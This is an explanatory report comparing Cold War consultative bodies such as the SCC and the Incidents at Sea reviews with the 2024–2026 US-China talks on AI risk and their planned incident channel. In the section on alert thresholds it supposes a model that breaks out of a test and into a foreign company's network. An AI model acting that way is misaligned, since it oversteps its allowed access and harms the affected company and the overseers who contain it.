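# What regularly scheduled consultations between rival states achieved, and what that implies for talks on AI risk

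## What a standing consultation is and which ones the Cold War rivals had

A standing consultative body is a forum that governments create by an agreement or understanding and that meets on a regular schedule, not only when one side asks. The best-known examples date from 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to limit their nuclear weapons and keep their warships from colliding. Officials from both countries then met to work out how to carry out the agreements, question each other about suspicious activity and review dangerous encounters at sea. The United States and China have had a similar military forum since 1998. In September 2026 they also agreed on a dialogue about artificial intelligence (AI) and a direct line for AI incidents, which the record of the older bodies can inform.

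Several other kinds of contact between rivals resemble a standing consultation. At a summit, heads of government meet for a few days and sign what their officials have prepared, as President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev did in Moscow in May 1972. A treaty negotiation ends once the parties sign a text or give up. A hotline carries urgent messages at any hour, but governments don't use it to review the past year's incidents one by one. In unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track 2, scholars and retired officials speak only for themselves, so they can speak freely but cannot answer a formal question on a government's behalf. An international agency with its own inspectors has the most authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sends its staff into nuclear facilities, and its board can find a state in breach of its obligations. By contrast, everyone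 who takes part in a standing consultative body works for one of the governments.

In practice, standing consultations overlap with other kinds of contact. The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), the main Soviet-American body, could also discuss new arms limits, as negotiators do, and its members could write to each other between meetings. But they also had a duty to meet again, whatever had happened since the last meeting.

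### Two rivals without a judge

In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had large arsenals of long-range missiles, and both were working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which use interceptor missiles to shoot down incoming warheads. A state that faces such a defence has a reason to build more offensive missiles to overwhelm it, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) on the subject explains. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and produced two documents, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with at most 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. For five years, the Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and capped the launchers on submarines,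 as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* summarises. On 25 May, the day before the SALT signing, the two governments had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other.

Both sides relied on national technical means to check on each other. These are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which it can use without entering the other's territory. For example, a satellite could photograph a new radar under construction. In Article XII of the ABM Treaty (1972), each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately conceal things from them.

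Neither government gave an outside judge any part in settling disputes. The treaty doesn't explain why, but its other terms suggest an explanation. Evidence of a violation would usually come from secret satellites, and showing it to an arbiter would have revealed what those satellites could see. Article XV also let either government withdraw on six months' notice if it decided for itself that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. A state that reserves that judgement for itself has little reason to accept a court's opinion about a disputed radar. Both countries also held a veto in the UN Security Council, so nobody could have enforced a ruling against them.

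### What the commission could do

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty gives the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) seven tasks, five of which are to "consider" an issue. These issues include compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", unintended interference with satellites, changes in the strategic situation, and proposals for amendment. Each side was also to supply information "on a voluntary basis". The two sides were to "agree upon" only the procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling surplus systems.

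According to NTI's history of the treaty, the parties also agreed, in a statement attached to the text, to use the SCC to discuss limits on future missile defences based on different physical principles from the interceptors and radars of the day. Nobody could yet write those limits in detail. The provision is relevant to AI because the technology under discussion changes from one meeting to the next.

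The commission's working arrangements were modest. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972) that founded it, each country appointed a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it thought necessary. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Under the *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations*, the commissioners took turns in the chair, could form working groups, and kept the proceedings private unless both agreed to publish them. By May 1976 the commission had held eight sessions, lasting from just over two weeks to eleven weeks, according to *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), an American government paper in the CIA's archive.

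The SCC could not rule on disputes. A joint finding that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty would have needed the Soviet commissioner's agreement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the SCC could not impose sanctions either, but credits it with keeping the two countries in communication when other diplomacy broke down. A government that disliked an answer could raise the matter again at the next session, complain in public, or leave the treaty, as the United States did in 2002.

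### The main bodies

Later agreements borrowed from the SCC, but not all of them kept its calendar.

| Body | Founded | Required frequency | Task | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) | 1972 | At least two sessions a year, more on request | Carry out the ABM Treaty and the SALT agreements; discuss compliance | Ended with the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002 |
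| Incidents at Sea reviews | 1972 | One meeting a year | Review how the two navies have followed the rules of conduct | Unclear; the navies met in May 2021 |
| Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) | 1987 | None; meets if either side asks | Resolve compliance questions; agree on measures to make the treaty work better | Treaty no longer in force |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (START I) | 1991 | None; meets if either side asks | The same, with special sessions for urgent concerns | Treaty no longer in force |
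| US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | 1998 | One meeting a year, plus expert working groups | Discuss the safety of military ships and aircraft | Active; annual session in November 2026 |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission (New START) | 2010 | At least two meetings a year, unless both sides agree otherwise | Resolve compliance questions; make technical changes | Treaty expired on 5 February 2026 |

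The commissions of the INF Treaty, which dealt with intermediate-range missiles, and of START I, which reduced long-range ones, do not strictly fit the definition of a standing consultative body because they met on request. The INF parties were to meet "if either Party so requests" (treaty text reproduced in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute*, 2016), and START I followed the same rule. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, a U.S. government commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains that a party had to attend once the other had asked. The START I negotiators then tightened the procedure. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* gave the other side 14 days to reply and allowed a session even if the agenda held a single question.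 According to the FAS commentary, the second rule was added because Soviet officials had resisted a session of the INF commission on costs alone.

A commission that meets on request can fall idle when no party asks for a session. The INF commission's session in November 2016 was its first since 2003, according to Tabirian's *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week* (2016). By then, New START's commission had gone back to meeting twice a year. Its two delegations could also change technical provisions of the treaty's protocol by themselves, as long as the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations, according to the State Department fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010). An amendment to the treaty still had to go through the US Senate. The START I commission had used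 a similar power for matters such as how to confirm the dimensions of a submarine missile's first stage.

Neither of the two maritime forums involves counting weapons. The Incidents at Sea Agreement requires a yearly meeting to review compliance, which U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* describes as a professional discussion of matters such as Russian intercepts of American aircraft. According to a summary from FAS, the first meeting led to a 1973 protocol in which each navy promised not to simulate attacks on the other country's nonmilitary ships. The most recent consultation that can be confirmed from the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) and later public announcements took place on 25 May 2021.

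The MMCA rests on a 1998 text that the two countries' defence ministries signed, *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America*, which provides for an annual meeting of two to three days, led by an admiral or general from each side. Article VIII leaves disagreements about the agreement itself to "consultation between the Parties", so here too no third party rules on disputes. The meetings stopped between December 2021 and April 2024, according to the Institute of Regional Studies, a Pakistani research institute. In May 2026, officers from both countries held a working group in Hawaii, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). They held a second working group and the annual session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). They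 also agreed on the agenda for the 2027 working groups, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

The MMCA, which limits no weapons, has outlived all the nuclear commissions. A commission that exists to implement a treaty has no work left once the treaty is gone. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and six months later Washington was still declining Moscow's offer to keep the treaty's limits, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) noted in September that no nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries remained in force. The two countries did agree, in the week New START expired, to restore a high-level military dialogue that had stopped in 2021, according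 to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026), but that dialogue is between senior officers and has no arms treaty to implement.

### Applying the comparison to AI

Talks on AI need their own vocabulary. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into a power company's protected network. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, engineers might build a copy of the power company's network, instruct the model to break in and record how far it gets. These terms would have to serve the purpose that "launcher" and "interceptor" served in 1972, though a model's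 capabilities are harder to observe than a launcher, which satellites can photograph.

Four features of the older bodies could carry over to talks on AI risk, and a forum can have any of them without the others. A fixed date obliges both sides to meet whether or not anyone has a complaint. In a technical working group, specialists from both sides turn a general commitment into definitions, procedures or measurements. In a compliance query, one side formally asks the other about something it has done that may break an agreement, and expects an answer. A crisis channel is a permanently available line or office for urgent messages. It is separate from the scheduled meetings but can be used to arrange them. Under START I, for example, a government could request a session through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communication offices that Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1987 to set up.

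Whether these consultations worked depends on what counts as success. One measure is whether they settled disputes, meaning that a complaint ended with an explanation or a remedy that both sides accepted. A second is whether behaviour changed, for example if pilots stopped flying low over the other navy's ships or builders altered a structure. A third is whether the two sides stayed in contact when relations were bad. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the naval historian Winkler (2022) describes how the American and Soviet navies did this in May 1980, holding their yearly review five months after the invasion of Afghanistan.

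Contact is the easiest of these to demonstrate and by itself the least valuable. At the INF commission's 2016 session, both sides raised their concerns but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Settled disputes are harder to verify because nearly all these bodies worked in private. The 1976 paper in the CIA archive described the SCC as useful in "clarifying and removing questions and ambiguities", but this was one participant's opinion of its own forum, and the privacy rule kept outsiders from checking it. Changed practices at sea and dismantled launchers are better evidence because outsiders could see them.

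## The US-China government talks on AI from 2024 to December 2026

The United States and China have held two confirmed rounds of government talks on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in the United States in September 2026. They planned another for November 2026, but neither government appears to have confirmed that it took place. They have published no schedule beyond that date, so the dialogue is not yet a standing consultative body like the Soviet-American commission, which had to meet at least twice a year.

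### Geneva, Lima and a gap of more than two years

Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva meeting, held under President Joe Biden. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the American delegation had two leaders, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy staff) and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. China's science ministry, economic planning agency, internet regulator and industry ministry had supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

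The two delegations seem to have come for different reasons. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing treated the talks as one part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much as it had treated earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI. A government that values talks mainly as a sign of good relations has a reason to suspend them when relations worsen, which is when a channel for managing risk is most needed.

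The two governments later agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but they did not hold it while Biden was in office. In November 2024, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Ahead of the 2026 dialogue, Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel and the State Department envoy's post ended with the change of administration in Washington.

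No official talks on AI followed for more than two years. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found this remarkable given how fast the technology was developing and how many incidents involved frontier models (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

### From the Beijing summit to the September agreement

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A month earlier, the American company Anthropic had limited the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at hacking. Lizzi Lee, a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thinks Mythos was part of the reason AI safety came up. Chinese officials had at first dismissed the model as hype, or as a pretext for denying China access, but then began to worry that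 American firms would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems exposed. According to The Wire China, American media reported three AI topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Neither government confirmed the list.

On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The summit also led to a Board of Trade, which would discuss tariff cuts, and a Board of Investment, chaired by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that Washington had publicized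 deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

By then responsibility for AI was moving from diplomats to trade negotiators. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, gives as a reason that the two trade teams already had a fairly frequent and stable channel after several rounds of trade talks. It predicted that the AI talks would therefore lean towards trade matters such as export controls. In July Reuters reported that the two governments were planning the dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026).

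The AI dialogue began on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees China's economic relations with the United States, was to lead the Chinese delegation. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry afterwards described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations and said that follow-up work would go through the same mechanism. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent used the weekend to work on a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) summarised the exchanges with the stock phrase "candid, in-depth and constructive", which does not show what the officials discussed.

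Xi arrived in Washington a few days later for a state visit. He told Trump on 24 September that the two countries could continue the AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse of the technology, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of their talks. Trump replied, according to the same report, that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

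The governments then published separate texts of their agreement. The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the text from China's State Council. The two are nearly identical, and both provide for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that the two sides had agreed to use the term. The State Council continued to call it AI. The White House also expected the next exchange "by November 2026", which allowed for an earlier meeting, while the State Council expected it "in November 2026".

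The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the most detailed public agenda for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. They would also have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The exchange of best practices could be quite limited. For example, American officials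 could explain how they test whether a model can break into a network without revealing how any particular model scored.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, but not the English version, says Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation.

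The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement. He told CNBC that the two presidents wanted a human involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the trip's main achievements.

It is hard to tell how much the two presidents agreed on. "Any military decisions" covers far more than "major military actions". An AI system that picks a target for a single drone makes a military decision, but few people would call one drone strike a major action. Later in the interview Bessent used the narrower version, saying that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He did not say whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither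 Xinhua's English report nor the Chinese-language one mentions military decisions. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, but it could also apply to civilian AI such as chatbots. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now, the agreement rests on one American official's account, which makes it weaker evidence than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

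The table compares what officials and state media on each side have reported since September.

| Point | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Date of the next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Link to the trade consultations | Bessent worked on the channel during the September trade talks | Commerce ministry placed the first dialogue within the trade consultations |
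| Methods for testing models before release | Bessent expected an exchange | Not in Xinhua's reports of the summit |
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | Xi called for it in September and November |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not in Xinhua's reports of the summit |

### Whether the November round took place

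Neither government appears to have announced a date, venue or delegation for the round planned for November. None is given in Xinhua's two reports of the Shenzhen summit or in Reuters' account of Bessent's interview the day after. This is more striking because the Chinese commerce ministry did publicise a comparable meeting. According to Ng, it announced on 19 November that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would follow soon.

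Officials may have met on AI without saying so, they may have postponed the round, or the two governments may have counted the summit itself as the round. The last possibility fits Bessent's earlier statement that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. Xinhua named four of the Chinese officials present, all senior political figures: Cai Qi, Foreign Minister Wang Yi, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Huang Kunming. It did not name the others. An hour with the two presidents, who also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, would have left little time to compare methods for testing AI models.

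Trump and Xi are expected to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. The known agenda is mostly economic. The two sides still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a round of the AI dialogue in Miami.

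### What is public about the design

The Treasury has been the most visible American department in the 2026 talks, whereas the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in Geneva. It is less clear which ministry leads for China. The commerce ministry reported the September dialogue, which falls within trade consultations that He Lifeng leads, but the foreign ministry announced the dialogue in May and has continued to answer questions about it. Neither government seems to have named a permanent head of delegation for AI.

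Because the AI talks are linked to trade, they can use the frequent meetings that trade teams would hold anyway. But the link exposes them to problems in trade relations. If the tariff truce lapsed and the consultations stopped, the AI dialogue would lose its only known venue. Trade negotiators also do not normally test AI models, so the exchange that Bessent described would need specialists from other agencies or from AI companies. Neither government has said who those specialists would be.

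The published agenda covers the risks and benefits of AI in general. Bessent added testing before release and human judgment, and the incident channel is a separate part of the same agreement. Much else remains open:

- **Frequency.** The September texts give a date for one further exchange and no interval after that.
- **Staff.** Neither side has announced a permanent office or secretariat for the dialogue.
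- **Working groups.** The Board of Trade has a group for agriculture, but neither government has announced one for AI.
- **Alert thresholds.** Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, a model might break out of a test and into a foreign company's network, and the published texts do not settle whether that would count.

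The founders of the Soviet-American commission decided at the start how often it would meet and how it would be staffed. But they had a treaty to carry out, so they knew what the commission would have to discuss. The AI dialogue has no such agreement, and its members would first have to decide what they want from each other.

### What each government says it wants

American officials present the dialogue as a way to manage risk without slowing down. In his November speech Bessent said that the two countries had to reconcile "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", and warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. He told CNBC that American companies needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant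 to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This position is compatible with a dialogue for exchanging views and sending alerts, but would be much harder to reconcile with an agreement that limited what American companies could build.

Chinese officials put more weight on coordination, and they tie AI to the wider relationship. On 28 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). He added that China was willing to keep talking with the United States and called those talks integral to a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Beijing also has competing aims. Lee argues in the DigiChina forum that Chinese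 leaders want protection from cyberattacks but also see AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, as a chance to leap ahead.

The sharpest conflict is over chips. On Monday 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. According to AsiaOne, the measures also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent said afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed". The most advanced chip Chinese buyers could still get with a licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product.

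Washington treats these controls and the safety talks as separate policies. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Xi seems to see them as connected. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he said at the White House in September that the two countries should each play to their strengths and not guard against each other. He did not mention chips there, but export controls are the clearest case of one country guarding against the other in AI. Chinese state media and commentators have been more direct. Before the visit, Asia Times reported their argument that more restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

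Beijing objects to American chip controls as a hostile act, but it also limits its own companies' purchases of the chips that Washington does allow. The Trump administration had approved sales of the H200 to Chinese AI companies by May, but Beijing held up the deal. According to Lee, Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power, while security officials feared a deeper dependence on American technology. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China.

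The timing of the November controls could still have caused trouble for the talks. In Busan in October 2025, each government had pledged to avoid steps that the other would see as a major escalation, and chip controls were among the main examples, as Paul Triolo explains in the DigiChina forum. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi nonetheless asked for closer coordination on AI safety, and neither of Xinhua's reports on the meeting mentioned chips.

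## Meetings fixed in advance and what happened when they lapsed

A government that asks a rival for a meeting takes a risk. Critics at home may call the request weak, and the rival may want something in return or may not reply. If both governments have already promised to meet every May, neither has to ask. Three further claims build on this argument for a fixed date. Officials can save complaints for the meeting, including minor ones that would not justify a diplomatic protest on their own. Officers at sea have a reason to behave, because an admiral from their own service will have to explain what they did. And skipping a scheduled meeting shows the other side that something is wrong, which a government may prefer not to reveal.

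Any of these claims can turn out false. Officers who harass the other side's ships may be following orders, and a government may be happy for everyone to notice its absence. Three forums with a required schedule provide some evidence. The American and Soviet navies kept up their yearly reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement through the tensions of the 1980s. Beijing cancelled the US-China maritime safety meetings under the MMCA in 2022, and they resumed in 2024. The commission of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, never met again after October 2021.

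### The 1972 rules and the route of a complaint

As the Soviet navy grew in the 1960s, Soviet and American crews began to harass each other around the world. They buzzed ships, tracked them with weapons-targeting radar, shone searchlights onto their bridges and steered at each other to see who would turn first (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber that had made several close passes of the aircraft carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on board.

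Washington proposed talks in 1968 and Moscow accepted in 1970. The negotiators then needed only two sessions of nine days each. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* credits this to the naval staff, who kept the discussion practical. The Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships and aircraft, while the Americans wanted only general rules of conduct. Moss, a historian at the U.S. Naval War College, explains in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Soviets gave way on the promise that the question could come up again. Russian officials were still raising it 45 years later.

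The rules are fairly loose. Ships must stay "well clear" of each other, and a ship watching another must not embarrass or endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge. They must keep out of the way of a carrier launching or recovering aircraft. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side also gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The two navies need a forum to discuss rules like these, because "well clear" means only what they come to accept in practice.

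A complaint began with the ship's crew recording the incident. If the navy's staff thought it worth raising, the naval attaché at the embassy took it directly to the other navy. The two navies then discussed it at their yearly review, which alternated between the two capitals. They kept the proceedings to themselves. The U.S. Navy's headquarters had a stamp for the papers reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", according to another U.S. Naval Institute article, which compares the agreement with the MMCA.

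Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* describes the first review, in May 1973. Vice Admiral Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his staff to take no interest in Soviet secrets, to accept that the Russians could be right and to be completely honest. Then the Soviet delegation's luggage missed its connection in New York. When Admiral Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel falsely replied that his people hadn't finished searching it, though he never understood why he said so. Alekseyev praised Weinel's honesty for the rest of the visit.

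The best evidence that the reviews changed behaviour comes from John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy under President Ronald Reagan. Three weeks after the 1983 review, Lehman told reporters that when certain kinds of Soviet harassment had begun to form a pattern, the Americans had raised them at the next yearly meeting "and those practices stopped". Winkler reports that Lehman also said the Soviets had complained about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers near American exercises, and that the Americans had changed their procedures. Lehman's claim about the Soviets is one side's account of the other, but his claim about his own pilots is harder to dismiss because a navy secretary had little reason to invent a concession.

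Soviet officers made concessions too. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and say he would punish the man. Schoette called this unheard of in arms control talks. The admiral could probably say it because journalists would not report it the next day.

### What the incident counts show

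Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, writes that incidents fell from one hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. In October 1973, the agreement's second year, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides in the Arab-Israeli war, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them.

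Other figures suggest a smaller drop in incidents. According to Bogart's review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, the book lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972 and more than 300 reportable incidents since. That is about nine a year before the agreement and about seven a year from then until 2016, when the book's account ends. But the later total includes incidents with the Chinese navy, and the two totals may not count the same kind of event. They also conflict with Pedrozo's figures, since forty incidents a year would exceed 300 in eight years. The agreement may also have raised the later count by giving crews a procedure for reporting incidents they would once have ignored.

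A count of incidents also gives a searchlight the same weight as a collision. In another review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, McKinney (2019) says the book shows that incidents became dramatically less severe as well as less frequent. But part of the fall in severity came before the agreement. More than a hundred airmen died in encounters during the 1950s, when American aircraft flew along and inside Soviet borders to find radars. Those flights became rarer after 1960 as satellites took over the work. McKinney's main criticism is that Winkler interviewed almost every important American but used almost no Russian sources. Readers therefore can't tell from the book whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were the ones who had improved.

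### The reviews from 1980 to 1988

In April 1980 the USS Harlan County, a landing ship, was observing Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six Soviet violations of the agreement between 11 and 18 April and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. Two more incidents followed on 20 and 26 April. The annual review was due to begin in Moscow on 12 May, less than five months after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan.

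According to Winkler, Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the U.S. Navy, considered postponing the review. Defense Department officials had already considered delaying it or moving it to neutral Vienna because of Afghanistan. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against both ideas. Cifrino warned that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and insist on renegotiating the agreement, and added that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went, since by this reasoning the Harlan County incidents were a reason to attend.

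This episode supports the argument for a fixed date better than any of the incident counts. With Soviet troops in Afghanistan, hardly anyone in Washington would have requested a friendly meeting between admirals. If the agreement had provided for meetings only on request, American officials could have let the year pass without one by doing nothing. Because the date was fixed, they had to decide to stay away, and a lawyer could tell them what the consequences would be.

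The Americans showed their displeasure more mildly, by cutting back the entertainment. When the talks were in Moscow, they turned down lavish social events outside the city. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 it saw the Smithsonian museums and a home-and-garden store in suburban Virginia. The talks stayed cordial from 1981 to 1983.

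On 1 September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, west of Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreck. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped, according to Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet. The attachés deserve more credit for this than the yearly meeting, which was months away. But Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth recalled that at the 1984 review the Soviet officers discussed their conduct openly and did everything they could to save the agreement.

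The Americans broke the schedule once, in 1985. After Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer, was killed in East Germany, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger moved the May review to November. By then, all other contacts between the two militaries had stopped, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's comparison with the MMCA.

In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the USS Caron and the USS Yorktown off the Crimean Peninsula. The American ships were there to challenge a rule that foreign warships needed permission to cross Soviet territorial waters. The Incidents at Sea Agreement covers only the high seas, so it did not clearly apply, but the navies discussed the collisions at that summer's review. A Soviet admiral called such voyages "unnecessarily provocative", and Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the American representative, agreed and afterwards recommended that his side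 back off.

Diplomats did not settle the legal dispute until September 1989, when both governments accepted in a joint statement at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that warships may cross territorial waters without notice or permission. In McKinney's reading, the Americans in return no longer saw a need to demonstrate the right so provocatively. The admirals could not have made this bargain themselves, but Mustin had heard the Soviet objection from another officer and reported it to Washington.

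After the Cold War, the reviews became almost a formality, and later they lapsed for several years at a time. Moss notes that the two navies met in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017, and that in November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. A yearly meeting evidently does not stop pilots from flying close when their government wants them to.

### The Chinese version

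American negotiators avoided the words "incidents at sea" when they drew up the MMCA in the 1990s, because they did not want to treat China as a Cold War enemy. But they copied much of the older American-Soviet agreement, including yearly consultations, alternating hosts and confidential proceedings. They left out the signals that American and Soviet captains had used to tell each other their intentions. Some of these were later supplied by a code that a group of western Pacific navies drafted in 2000, and 21 navies, including China's, reconfirmed it in 2014. The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters between ships in November 2014 and on rules for aircraft in 2015.

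China and the United States still disagreed about what their ships were allowed to do. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls the fish, oil and other resources in an exclusive economic zone that extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. China regards foreign military surveillance in its zone as a hostile act that it may restrict, but the United States holds that any country may gather intelligence there without permission. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such dispute over the high seas, since both had large fleets and wanted to sail everywhere.

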